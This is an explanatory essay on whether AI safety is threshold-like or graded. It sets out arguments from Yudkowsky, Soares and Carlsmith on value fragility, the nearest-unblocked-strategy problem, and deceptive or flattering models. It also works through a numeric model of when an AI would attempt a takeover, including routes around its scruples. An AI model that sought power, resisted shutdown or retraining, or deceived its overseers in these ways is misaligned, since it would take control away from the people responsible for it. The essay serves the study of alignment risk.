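# Is AI safety all-or-nothing? Thresholds, degrees and partial understanding of a model's objectives

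## What a safety threshold is, and what counts as partial understanding

AI safety is research that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what the people who build and use it intend. Alignment is unfinished for systems much more capable than people, and researchers disagree about how much partial progress is worth. Some think an AI whose objectives are mostly right may be no safer than one whose objectives are wrong, while others think each partial gain lowers the risk. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words. "Safe", "partly understood" and "threshold" each have several meanings, and whether safety is all-or-nothing partly depends on which meanings are used.

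Whether an AI counts as safe depends on which harm it must be safe from. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the harm to be a takeover by AI systems that flagrantly goes against what their designers and users intend. In a later version, he writes of avoiding a "loss of control" scenario. He rejects a much higher standard, under which an AI is aligned only if people would happily give it almost unlimited power. An AI could meet the lower standard without meeting the higher one, so people who disagree about whether "nearly aligned" is good enough may only have different standards in mind.

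### How a network comes to have an objective nobody wrote

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which turn an input such as a question into an output such as a reply. Programmers do not write the weights. They start from random values, run the network on an example, score the output, and let an algorithm nudge every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. Then they repeat this an enormous number of times. For the language models behind chatbots, the score at first measures how well the network predicts the next word of a text; in later stages, people or automatic checks score whole answers and whole tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe such AIs as "grown rather than crafted" on its companion website, in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*

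The scores constrain what the network does on the training examples but leave open what it does elsewhere. For example, a warehouse robot might learn to fetch damaged parcels in a simulation where every damaged parcel happens to have a red label. Weights that steer the robot towards damage and weights that steer it towards red labels would both earn a perfect score, so the scores don't favour either set. If training produces the second set, the robot will fetch intact parcels with red labels in a real warehouse, even though no programmer wrote an instruction to fetch red things.

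An AI system's *objective* is whatever its behaviour tends to bring about or favour, whether or not anyone intended it. This definition applies whether or not the system has desires or experiences. The objective also need not be a single goal, since a network's behaviour may favour different things in different settings. The red label and the training score are both *proxies*, measurable or learned stand-ins for what people want.

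### Two ways of knowing an objective partly

A developer may specify what they want by writing rules, collecting examples of good conduct, or rewarding a measurable result such as the number of customer complaints resolved. Each method captures only part of what the developer wants. The number of complaints resolved, for instance, doesn't measure whether the model told customers the truth.

Developers can also work out part of what a network computes. They can print out every weight, but nobody can tell from a list of billions of numbers what they do together. *Interpretability* is the study of a network's internal workings to learn what it computes and why. *Coverage* is the share of a network's behaviour or computation that an explanation accounts for. A team might be able to explain how a network adds two-digit numbers and recognises French, but not what determines whether it follows an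 instruction.

A team could have either of the two kinds of knowledge without the other. It could read an objective in full and find it to be a bad one, or it could train a good one without reading anything. In this sense, the forum post *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* calls interpretability neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment. That is logically correct, but reading an objective can still be useful, since a developer who finds a bad one in time can retrain the system or decline to use it.

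Percentages are ambiguous in both cases. "Ninety per cent right" might mean that the AI behaves well on 90% of occasions, that its objective contains 90% of the things people value, or that it contains all of them with each slightly off. The first can be true of an AI with bad objectives, just as an embezzler behaves honestly on most working days. Coverage is similarly ambiguous, because an explanation can predict 90% of a network's outputs while tracing far less than 90% of the computation that produces them.

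### Thresholds, degrees and proportion

A *threshold property* is absent below some level of an input and present above it, so progress that falls short of that level has no benefit. Staying afloat is close to a threshold property. The *Titanic*'s hull had sixteen compartments, and four of them could fill with water without danger (Hansson 2006, *Safe Design*). Twelve dry compartments were enough to keep the ship afloat, but with nine it would still have sunk, just as it would with six.

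A *graded property* increases gradually with its input, though not necessarily in proportion to it. For example, the time a ship with a hole in its hull takes to sink is graded, because each additional dry compartment gives passengers more time to get off. The number of dry compartments thus has a threshold effect on one property and a graded effect on another, so the question of whether the hull "has a threshold" is unclear unless the property is specified.

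The ship example also shows that a threshold can be short of perfection. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to the all-or-nothing end of the debate, yet they answer "No" when asked whether alignment is all-or-nothing. They think a builder who knew enough could in principle give an AI some *error tolerance*, meaning its motives could differ somewhat from the intended ones without causing a catastrophe. But they deny that a mostly aligned AI would bring mostly acceptable results.

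*Proportionate safety* is the claim that a given share of understanding or correctness removes roughly the same share of the risk. This is much stronger than saying that safety comes in degrees, so someone can reject it without believing in a threshold.

### Curves of risk against understanding

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% if people understand nothing about an AI's objective and zero, or very nearly zero, if they understand everything. These numbers are invented for illustration, and they don't determine how the risk changes between the two extremes. Here is how much a research programme would reduce the risk by moving from 40% understanding to 60%, for several possible risk curves.

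| Shape of the curve | Risk at 40% | Risk at 60% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 30% | 20% | down 10 points |
| S-curve, steepest at 50% | 44% | 6% | down 38 points |
| S-curve, steepest at 80% | 50% | 49% | down about 1 point |
| Step at 90% | 50% | 50% | none |
| Rise to a peak at 60%, then fall | 60% | 65% | up 5 points |

The straight line represents proportionate safety. The S-curves follow the formula R = 50 / (1 + e^((u − m)/5)), where R is the risk in per cent, u is the percentage understood and m is the value of u at which risk falls fastest. Each gain in understanding lowers the risk, but most of the reduction comes within a narrow band around m. The step represents a true threshold. On the last shape, risk rises linearly from 50% to 65%, then falls linearly to zero.

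Progress from 40% to 60% can remove most of the risk on one graded curve and almost none on another. Over this range, the late S-curve and the step are nearly indistinguishable, so a team that saw no benefit could not infer that it faced a threshold. It also could not infer that the work was useless, because in either case it has to pass through 60% to reach the range where risk falls sharply.

One way that understanding a model better can increase risk is by making its developer less cautious. Drivers are known to have driven faster, or braked later, in cars with better brakes, and Hansson gives this as an example of people compensating for technical improvements by taking more risks. He does not claim that better brakes cause more deaths overall. Similarly, an AI developer might interpret part of a network, find nothing alarming, and therefore give the system wider access or drop another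 precaution. Whether this adds more risk than the new knowledge removes is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between companies.

Understanding, on the horizontal axis, has no natural unit, so stretching the scale in some places and squeezing it in others can turn the straight line into an S-curve. The claim that safety is proportional to understanding therefore depends on the choice of scale. Continuous rescaling of this kind cannot remove a jump or flatten a hump, so the claims that there is a jump, or that risk rises before it falls, do not depend on that choice.

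### Four claims that people run together

A person who calls AI safety "all-or-nothing" may be making any of four claims, and each has its own input and its own output.

The outcome claim is that, for an AI of a given power, once its objective differs from the intended one by more than a certain amount, the outcome changes from good to catastrophic with little in between. Whether this is true does not depend on whether anyone has ever looked inside a network.

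The guarantee claim is about what people can prove, which depends on how much they have checked. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a knife is in one of ten drawers, with each drawer equally likely, and a 50% chance that it is in none of them. After four empty drawers, the chance that a knife remains is 37.5%; after six it is about 29%, and after nine about 9%. The risk falls with each empty drawer, but only opening the tenth can guarantee that there is no knife. (The arithmetic assumes that nobody is moving the knife to places the searcher has not looked, an assumption that a deceptive AI might break.) Carlsmith makes a similar distinction between an AI that will not take over, which a safe outcome requires, and people's confidence that it will not. He calls going ahead without justified confidence a "cross-your-fingers" strategy. Such a strategy can succeed, but it is frightening because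 it leaves people uncertain whether a catastrophe is coming.

According to the irreversibility claim, people can notice and repair a failure of alignment only until AI reaches some level of power, the *point of no return*. Carlsmith describes a related condition in which AI systems are in a position to take over, so that avoiding a takeover depends on their not choosing to attempt one. Whether the world enters that condition depends on its defences as well as on the AI. He thinks it plausible that people should aim to avoid at least the easiest version, in which a single system could take over alone.

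The effort claim is that expected risk, the chance of each bad outcome weighted by how bad it is, stays flat as people put in more work and then drops suddenly. But expected risk can fall smoothly with effort even when outcomes change suddenly, particularly where nobody knows how much effort that change requires. For example, an archer's arrow either hits the target or misses it, but practice gradually raises the chance of a hit.

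One claim can hold where another fails. If outcomes jump but people can still switch the system off and retrain it, the outcome claim is true at a level of capability where the irreversibility claim does not apply. If a powerful AI locks in a world slightly worse than the one people wanted, the failure is permanent but the loss is modest, so the irreversibility claim holds without a jump in outcomes. The guarantee claim can be true of a harmless network. The effort claim could be true where the outcome claim is false, for instance if harm grew only gradually with the error in an objective, but the one method for correcting objectives did nothing until it was complete and then removed most of the error at once. Evidence for one claim therefore doesn't support another without further argument.

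### Absolute and relative safety

Engineers faced a similar confusion long before AI. In *Safety Engineering*, the philosopher of technology Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes *absolute safety*, the certainty that no accident or other harm will occur, from *relative safety*, where harm is unlikely but still possible. In everyday talk, people often mean absolute safety. Engineers can approach absolute safety but never fully achieve it, so regulations and standards set levels of relative safety, mostly high ones. Hansson says this ambiguity often causes misunderstandings between experts and the public.

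Aviation officially uses the relative sense. Training material from Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, defines safety as the state in which risks are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level", a definition from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for air travel. In *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2016) found that "safe", "secure" and "risky" often occur in comparative forms, such as "safer", in ordinary usage. They take this as evidence against all-or-nothing readings.

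A yes-or-no safety verdict can be based on a continuous quantity once someone sets an acceptable level. Engineers who apply a safety factor of 2 to a bridge design it to carry twice the greatest load they expect. If the building code requires a factor of 2, a design at 1.9 fails the code and one at 2.1 passes, though the second is only slightly stronger. A company deciding whether to release an AI model also needs a yes-or-no answer, and it can get one by setting a limit on estimated risk. The sharp cutoff comes from the company's rule and is not evidence that the danger itself changes abruptly at that point.

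A verdict can also be sharp because the standard is strict. The forum post *Is alignment even falsifiable?* uses the example of the absolute value function, which makes negative numbers positive and leaves the rest unchanged. Its graph is a V. A function is differentiable if it has a definite slope at every point, and this one fails only at the corner, at zero. The verdict "not differentiable" is true but omits nearly everything about the graph. Whether one bad point deserves that much weight for an AI depends on how likely the system is to reach it.

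Even relative safety may require more than a low estimate of risk. Hansson distinguishes *risk*, where people know the probabilities, as at a roulette table, from *uncertainty*, where they don't know them or know them only imprecisely, as when choosing between two dinner parties. The philosopher Niklas Möller argues in *Analysing Safety* (2005) that it is a mistake to define safety simply as the inverse of risk, because that definition leaves out deficiencies in knowledge. Suppose that two AI systems each carry an estimated 1% risk of disaster, but one estimate rests on years of close study and the other is little better than a guess. The systems are equally safe under the simple definition but not under Möller's. Reading part of a network might leave the best estimate at 1% but rule out some of the worst ways that estimate could be wrong, which would count as progress in safety only under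 Möller's definition.

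## The case that a partly aligned AI is not partly safe

Yudkowsky and Soares make the best-known case that partial alignment provides little safety. They grant that a skilled enough designer could build in some error tolerance, but argue that nobody now has that skill. Yudkowsky had already written in *AGI Ruin* that he does not mean ideal or provable alignment when he calls alignment "lethally difficult". On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares add that an AI could act nicely 95% of the time for many reasons that would not lead to a good outcome for people.

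The argument has four parts. Human values have many components, and losing one can spoil the rest. An AI that searches hard for the best option will sacrifice whatever its objective omits. If people forbid a bad option, the search will probably find a similar one they did not forbid. An AI's good behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of how it will behave once it is powerful.

### How losing one value could spoil the rest

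In *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend without helping anyone. A third makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is unsure whether this last case is possible. He thinks that more than one omission, though not every one, would be this damaging. In a companion post, *In Praise of Boredom*, he says that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would remove most of the future's expected value.

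One objection is that any capable agent would need boredom, because an agent that never tries anything new gets stuck. Yudkowsky replies that this justifies only as much exploration as is useful. Someone who moves to a new city and cares only about good dinners should try several restaurants, then eat at the best one every night. Human boredom is different because people want some novelty for its own sake, and he sees no reason for most possible minds to share that desire.

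The harm from leaving a value out of an AI's objective depends on how values combine. Suppose ten things matter and a society spends 10 units of resources on each. An AI takes over the budget with an objective that covers only nine of them. Spending on the tenth doesn't raise its score, so it moves those 10 units to the other nine, which then get about 11.1 each. If total value is the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts, it falls from 31.6 to 30, a loss of 5%. If total value is the product of the ten amounts, it falls to zero. These formulas are invented, but they show that we can't tell whether the result is a slightly worse world or a worthless one just from knowing that the AI left out one value in ten.

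Yudkowsky's examples suggest something closer to the product. A single repeated experience does seem nearly worthless, however pleasant it is. But these are thought experiments about extreme cases, and the essay mostly states its conclusion. He says a full defence would draw on about three quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. Awkwardly, the same reasoning could apply between people. If small differences in values are ruinous under strong optimisation, a future optimised for one person's values might look nearly worthless to their neighbour.

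The fragility argument concerns how bad it would be to miss the target, and a separate argument concerns how likely a miss is. *IABIED Book Review*, a forum post on the arguments for and against the 2025 book, compares picking a goal at random to shuffling metal parts and hoping for a Boeing 747. It also gives the main reply, that training doesn't pick at random. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of data points, and almost all of them predict new points terribly, yet trained neural networks regularly predict new cases well. So counting the bad possibilities doesn't show that training will land on one. This reply weakens the case for expecting a large miss, but it leaves open how bad a small one would be.

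### The strength of the search

In the budget example, the damage also depends on how much the AI controls. If it could move only 5 of the 100 units, it would take all 5 from the tenth good, and the product would fall by about 19%. If it could move 9, the product would fall by about 76%, and with 10 it would reach zero. The same flaw in an AI's objective can therefore be fairly harmless when the AI controls little and ruinous when it controls more. Theorems on incomplete objectives give conditions under which this happens.

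Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, applies this to current chatbots. He thinks no existing AI is aligned and most look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm. One of his reasons concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. He says that a model rated by slaveholders would learn to argue for slavery, and that a model learns to flatter if its raters prefer flattery to an unwelcome truth.

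This explanation fits the good behaviour of current models, but so does the hypothesis that their objectives are roughly right. Behaviour in situations where a model can do little harm doesn't distinguish well between the two.

### Prohibitions and the next-best option

When a developer notices a gap in an AI's objective, forbidding the bad result may not work. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, illustrates why with an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it begins planning to give people heroin, so its programmers add a large penalty for that. It then turns to cocaine. After the programmers forbid every known drug, it considers inventing a new one, then paying humans to administer heroin, then running an advertising campaign to persuade people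 to take heroin voluntarily.

Suppose the AI scores heroin at 90, cocaine at 89 and jokes at 20 (again, invented numbers). A penalty of 100 lowers heroin to −10, so cocaine now scores highest, still far ahead of jokes. In general, the AI now maximises U − P, where U is the original score and P is the penalty. The penalty doesn't change the scores of options outside the forbidden category, so the new best option is often the one most similar to the old best option.

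A patch can also appear to work. In the story, the ban on persuading people to use drugs sends the AI back to the garbage. But its capabilities keep growing until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. It then finds that it could alter people's brains so that they produce extreme levels of their own opiates. The programmers had no reason to forbid this earlier, because the AI could not yet consider it.

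Arbital gives three conditions for the problem. The AI chooses by searching for whatever satisfies some criterion. The domain is too complicated for people to list every similar option, unlike tic-tac-toe, where they can check every square. And people lack an exact definition of a good result, unlike in chess, where the rules determine who has won. The article recommends letting an AI act only within categories that people have approved, instead of allowing everything that isn't on a list of bans.

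In the article's comments, a critic named Paul says that "maximise X but avoid Y" is such an unpromising design that reasonable people would not build it. He sees the story as an argument against one approach to AI. The author answers that advanced systems will probably end up searching a large space of options for the one that maximises something, even if their designers didn't plan it. They don't resolve this disagreement, which matters a lot because the problem largely disappears for a system that does no such search.

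Another reply is that patches can teach a model more than they literally forbid. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* says that the people who patch current chatbots know their systems well enough to write a semi-general patch, or to fix the model instead. A person told not to give anyone heroin would normally understand that cocaine is forbidden too. Researchers can test whether a trained network learns the reason behind a correction or only the corrected examples, although success with chatbots would not establish that a much more capable system would generalize in the same way.

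### Tests under safe conditions

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI to testing a co-worker, Bob, who might become dictator of a country. Making Bob the mock dictator of a town would not be a good test, because the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up or deny him the job. Bob never gets the chance to order the army to intimidate parliament, so his good conduct is little evidence of what he would do if he had it.

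Researchers could try to trick an AI into believing it has a real opportunity to seize power. But an AI that falls for this differs from one that can find a real opportunity and check it in detail. Researchers could also try to read the AI's internal states, but they would need a theory of how those states change as the AI grows more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares think this theory would be untested in the conditions that matter, so their objection applies to partial understanding as well as to good behaviour.

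People who make this case use Newtonian mechanics as an example of a very successful theory that fails outside the conditions where it was tested. At 1% of the speed of light, a moving clock runs slow by only about 0.005%, which Newton's theory doesn't account for. At 90% of the speed of light, the clock runs slow by a factor of about 2.3. An engineer who had only seen slow-moving objects would have had few hints of this. However, the error grows smoothly with speed, so an engineer who could speed up gradually and correct the theory along the way would do much better than one who had to commit to a fast journey from the start. The example is therefore strongest if people get only one critical try.

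Gradual progress doesn't remove the difficulty on its own. In the comments on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one participant argues that even if AI moves continuously from weak to dangerous, alignment still has to carry over. Someone replies that the conditions do differ but might be similar in the relevant respects, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. I think the reply is right that a difference in conditions doesn't establish a high chance of failure. There must also be a reason why this particular difference matters. The Bob example gives one, but only for an AI whose good behaviour depends on its lack of power.

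### The comparison with a nuclear reactor

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI to a nuclear reactor, where a small change can turn a controlled process into a runaway one. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The *multiplication factor*, k, is the average number of splittings that each splitting causes. If one generation has N splittings, the nth generation after it has N × kⁿ.

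If each splitting atom causes an average of k further splittings, every chain dies out when k is below 1. One splitting then leads to an average total, including the first, of 1/(1 − k) splittings, which is 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Someone stacking uranium would see more activity with each addition, but the activity would level off each time as long as k stayed below 1. Above 1, it would keep growing until something stopped it.

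People can control a reactor at this point because some of the neutrons arrive late. About 99.35% are prompt, meaning they appear at once, and the other 0.65% come seconds to minutes later, as the products of fission decay (Homo Deus Lab's *Nuclear Reactor Control* gives these standard figures for uranium-235). If k is above 1 but below about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can't sustain the reaction alone, so its growth has to wait for the delayed ones. Above that, the prompt neutrons are enough, a condition called *prompt criticality*.

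*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, also on the book's website, describes how Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in 1942. Fermi raised k, the factor by which the reaction grows each generation, to 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. Each doubling took about 1,155 generations, so a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. After 28 minutes the activity had risen about 16,000-fold, as he expected, and he shut the pile down. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a factor of 1.001, with each generation lasting a thousandth of a second, the reaction would have doubled every 0.7 seconds, leaving almost no time for a person to insert a control rod.

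Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as a margin between a reactor and a nuclear explosion, which is a bit misleading because fuel for power reactors is not enriched enough to explode like a bomb. A runaway reaction can still melt the core and cause steam explosions. The Chernobyl design made this worse, according to the university notes *RMBK Boiling Water Reactors & Chernobyl*, because boiling increased the reaction, which caused more boiling, while the control rods took time to insert.

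According to *IABIED Book Review*, the book draws four difficulties from Chernobyl: speed, a narrow margin for error, self-amplification and complexity. For AI, the narrow margin is between a useful AI worker and one that sets off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating rate. So k corresponds to something like an AI's ability to improve AI, not to the accuracy of its objective. The comparison therefore doesn't support the claim that a 99% correct objective is as dangerous as a 50% correct one. It is more relevant to whether people would have time to notice and fix a mistake.

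The comparison holds to the extent that AI speeds up AI research. If each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of the same size, progress accelerates, and experience from before that point could be a poor guide to what follows. But AI research also has slow steps, such as building chips and running long experiments, and these might act like delayed neutrons. Nobody has measured a multiplication factor for AI, and the 0.65% figure is specific to uranium, so it can't be used to estimate any margin in AI.

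Yudkowsky and Soares draw a different lesson from Fermi's pile. It had few of the usual safety measures, and they argue that it was safe because Fermi understood the process well enough to predict which movement of the control rod would start sustained growth. They admit that he could have been wrong. The Castle Bravo bomb test produced three times its expected yield because the bomb's designers wrongly believed that one form of its lithium was inert.

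Critics reply that neural networks are unlike rockets or reactors. *IABIED Book Review* reports that researchers can often swap nearby layers of a language model without much loss of performance, while swapping a rocket's fuel tank for a fin would be fatal. This is decent evidence that networks keep working when damaged, but much weaker evidence that their objectives can tolerate errors, since a system could remain highly competent while pursuing the wrong thing.

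### Whether general intelligence has a threshold

Some alignment researchers argue separately that intelligence itself has a threshold. They draw an analogy with computing, where a *Turing-complete* system can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, but a system that falls just short of this property can't. They think general intelligence may be similar. People can build new concepts out of old ones indefinitely, so perhaps they could in principle model anything, while an AI below the threshold relies on a large stock of ready-made routines.

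If this is right, safety methods could fail suddenly. An interpretability tool might recognise every routine a network uses for deception but miss a new one that the AI devises. Studying weak general intelligence might not help much either, because ready-made routines would still produce most of the behaviour at first, and researchers would mainly learn how to control those routines.

Critics reply that nobody has shown that such a threshold exists. Even very simple systems can be Turing-complete, so if general intelligence is analogous, AI may have crossed the threshold long ago without any dramatic effect. Abilities that once seemed to require a core of general intelligence, such as playing strategic games and using language, have repeatedly turned out not to require one. A property can also be yes-or-no while the abilities behind it grow smoothly. If a jump occurred but ended below human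 level, people could still study the result and correct their mistakes. Defenders answer that a weak general intelligence would be hard to tell apart from a very capable system without the property, so people might miss the chance to do this.

The defenders' one piece of evidence is that people seem able to understand how any animal solves its problems. Without the threshold, they argue, there should be more minds that people can't follow. This evidence seems weak to me because it is compatible with people being much further along a continuous scale than other animals.

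Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on this argument. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call threshold effects in machine intelligence their best guess, but only a guess, and say their concerns don't depend on how fast progress is. Harms agrees that speed isn't essential. A commenter on *The Problem*, a post presenting the institute's position, disagrees, saying three years of work with near-human AI would make it much more complicated to judge whether a takeover is likely. The two positions are compatible if speed affects how confident one should be about the danger but not whether it exists.

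### The premises

It is tempting to give each premise below a probability and multiply them. Harms warns that this can make almost anything look unlikely, because people tend to pick middling numbers and forget that the premises are related. The method can mislead in the other direction too. Someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year, without thinking about any particular year, will arrive at a 63% chance of extinction within a century. The list is more useful for locating disagreements. For partial alignment to be catastrophic by the route that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, the following would need to be true:

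1. Training leaves the AI's objective different from the intended one in some way that matters. Evidence that networks learn the intended goal, including in situations unlike their training, would count against this.
2. The missing or distorted part is one that the rest of human value can't make up for. In the budget example, value has to behave more like the product than the sum.
3. The AI searches hard over a wide range of options. A system that imitates people, keeps to approved kinds of action or stops at "good enough" might never reach the extreme options where the flaw becomes serious.
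4. Corrections don't generalise to the options that people failed to foresee. Researchers can check this by correcting some kinds of bad behaviour and measuring others.
5. Good behaviour under testing doesn't carry over to conditions in which the AI could take control. Here experiments can only approximate the case of interest, so the theory connecting the two has to do more of the work.
6. The AI gains enough power for its objective to determine the outcome before people find and repair the flaw. If other systems or institutions can still constrain it, a bad objective may cause serious harm without deciding the future.

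## The case that partial safety lowers risk by degrees

An AI with a flawed objective might still be safe if it never searches hard for the future it likes best. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith bases his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares on this possibility. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that slightly wrong long-term goals would lead to a roughly valueless world if an AI optimised for them extremely hard. He also finds it plausible that current training methods give AIs strange motives. But he denies that people have to build an AI that they would be happy to see optimise that hard for its long-term goals.

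Yudkowsky calls an AI of that kind a *sovereign*. It wants exactly what people would want after enough reflection, so they could safely let it run the future with no way of stopping it. Carlsmith would rather build AIs that follow instructions and never go rogue. He counts resisting shutdown or retraining as going rogue, as well as seizing power. Such an AI is close to what researchers call *corrigible*, meaning willing to let the people responsible for it correct, retrain or shut it down. Carlsmith points out that even a sovereign with perfect values would probably take over, because power would help it achieve its goals, although people would like what it did afterwards.

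Carlsmith understands Yudkowsky and Soares to agree that corrigible AI is the better target for now, but they think attempts to build it will fail too. Yudkowsky has also commented that the book puts little weight on near misses because current methods are too crude to get that close. If he is right, error tolerance will help only if it covers large errors.

The standard an AI has to meet also depends on its job. In the comments on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, one participant would accept human-level goodness as the standard for Anthropic's AI, Claude, if they were confident it would never hold much power.

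### Rejecting actions and ranking outcomes

An AI may be motivated to work out which future is best and how to bring it about. It may also be motivated to reject certain kinds of action, such as lying. Carlsmith says an agent that is honest in this second way will refuse to lie now even if refusing predictably leads it to tell five lies later.

He wants AIs to follow instructions in the same way, considering only whether their present action follows the instructions. Such an AI would let people switch it off, whereas one that tried to maximise the number of instructions it followed over its lifetime would have a reason to resist.

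Carlsmith thinks motives of this second kind tolerate more error. He compares recognising cats with creating the most cat-like image possible. A network can reliably recognise cats in new photographs even if its concept of a cat is a bit odd. Creating the most cat-like image requires a better concept, because a search for the highest-scoring image can find one that scores highly only because the concept is wrong.

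Suppose an AI has 1,000 possible plans and a learned test of honesty that judges 995 of them correctly. The other five are dishonest, but the test gives them the highest honesty scores. Nearly every plan passes the test. If the AI picks the cheapest plan that passes, and cost is unrelated to honesty, it has about a 0.5% chance of picking one of the five. If it uses the same flawed test but picks the plan with the highest honesty score, it is certain to pick one of them.

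An AI might also care about what Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training and diverges from it in some unusual cases. But people's concepts of honesty differ too. Suppose Bob and Sally disagree about what counts as honest in a few far-fetched cases. If we trust Sally to be honest in some new situation, Bob won't necessarily lie in it, though the difference makes him harder to predict.

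Carlsmith adds that even an AI that looked for the most "schmonest" action available (honest by a slightly wrong standard) probably wouldn't take over the world, because power is useful for almost any long-term outcome but doesn't make the present action more honest. He presents this as his current guess and says he would like to see more rigorous arguments about how fragile corrigibility is. The literature has arguments that slightly wrong values are ruinous, but he knows of no similar argument about slightly wrong scruples.

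Katja Grace, who researches the risks of advanced AI, made a related argument by comparing human values to faces. Someone who wrote rules for drawing a face would probably leave out something important, yet networks that learn from photographs produce faces that look right. Perhaps an AI could learn human values closely enough in the same way. Critics reply that these networks produce typical faces and don't search for the most face-like image possible. Such a search can end in a pattern that scores very highly but looks nothing like a face. The example is therefore decent evidence that networks can learn a complicated concept well, but not that the learned concept would stay accurate under strong optimisation pressure.

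### Why an AI with some ambition might not seize power

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always see some benefit in controlling more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that seeing some benefit in power isn't enough to make an AI try to seize it. He thinks the choice depends on four things:

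- *Satisfaction* is how happy the AI is with the best option that doesn't involve going rogue.
- *Inhibition* is how averse it is to the things it would have to do to succeed.
- *Failure aversion* is how much it wants to avoid the consequences of a failed attempt.
- *Ambition* is how much it wants the power it could gain.

Suppose an AI that runs a company's warehouses finds a way to seize control of the company and much else. It scores continuing its work at 60, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed takeover at −100. It subtracts 30 from any attempt because it dislikes the deception involved. If its chance of success is 90%, an attempt scores 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−100) − 30 = 50. That is less than 60, so the AI keeps running the warehouses. Each row below changes only the details listed in it.

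| Case | Score for an attempt | Score for carrying on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 60 | Declines |
| No inhibition | 80 | 60 | Attempts |
| Failure no worse than carrying on | 66 | 60 | Attempts |
| Success worth 150 | 95 | 60 | Attempts |
| Carrying on worth only 40 | 50 | 40 | Attempts |
| 99% chance of success | 68 | 60 | Attempts |
| 99% chance of success, inhibition of 40 | 58 | 60 | Declines |

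Partial security lowers the risk by degrees, even though the AI's choice is all-or-nothing. In the starting case, neither the AI's inhibition nor its fear of failure is enough alone to hold it back, and small changes can reverse its choice. But developers wouldn't know the exact scores. Suppose they know everything except the AI's inhibition, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. With a 99% chance of success, the AI makes an attempt if its inhibition is below 38, so the risk of an attempt is 38%. If better security reduces its chance of success to 95%, the risk falls to 30%. At 90% the risk is 20%, and at 80% it is zero.

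Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an AI would be virtually certain to succeed at a takeover, with so many routes available that it could avoid doing anything it dislikes. Such an AI would take over if it preferred the outcome even slightly to carrying on as before. He doubts that this describes AIs of intermediate capability, whose options people can still restrict, though the assumption is much more plausible for a vastly superhuman AI.

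### How an AI might get round its scruples

Carlsmith admits that his approach has serious problems. The AI in the last row of the table declines because its inhibition is 40. But if it finds another route that involves no deception in the sense it cares about, its inhibition against that route might be only 5, and an attempt would score 93. This is the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy again, applied to an AI's scruples. Carlsmith notes that it would also affect an AI with ideal human scruples. If there are enough ways to take over, some of them will break none of the rules the AI accepts.

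In the earlier example with 1,000 plans, the filter worked because cost was unrelated to dishonesty. If the five dishonest plans were also the cheapest, the AI would pick one of them every time. This seems likely to be common, since breaking rules often helps with making money or achieving other goals.

Carlsmith thinks giving an AI absolute prohibitions is a bad idea, and that its scruples should have some finite weight. If the weight is too low, the AI will set its scruples aside when enough power is at stake. If it is too high, the AI will avoid anything with a slight chance of breaking a rule, so it won't be very useful.

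He would prefer AIs to have no long-term goals of their own, but companies will want some of them to work towards results that take years. He thinks an AI could do this because it was instructed to, much as a virtuous person might work hard to save children's lives because virtue requires it. Companies also have little reason to want an AI that cares about the whole future of the universe. An AI that checks other AIs for suspicious behaviour may not need long-term goals.

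Yudkowsky objects on more theoretical grounds. He argues that powerful agents will act as if they are maximising one consistent measure of value, because otherwise they can end up paying for a series of trades that leaves them where they started. An agent that refuses to lie now, even when refusing causes it to lie later, doesn't fit this description well. Carlsmith replies that the relevant theorems don't rule out an agent whose measure of value changes over time. The pressure on AIs to become consistent in this way also depends on the size of the losses, and it may be weak, since people who want to succeed usually gain more from charisma and energy than from making their preferences perfectly consistent.

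### Good behaviour in new situations

If an AI has strange motives, it will behave strangely in some situations. Carlsmith says this doesn't show that it will seek power in the situations where it could do serious damage. Image classifiers make mistakes on specially altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person, but can be reliable on ordinary new photographs. He thinks current AIs also behave fairly well in situations that differ somewhat from their training, and that people who treat bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easier.

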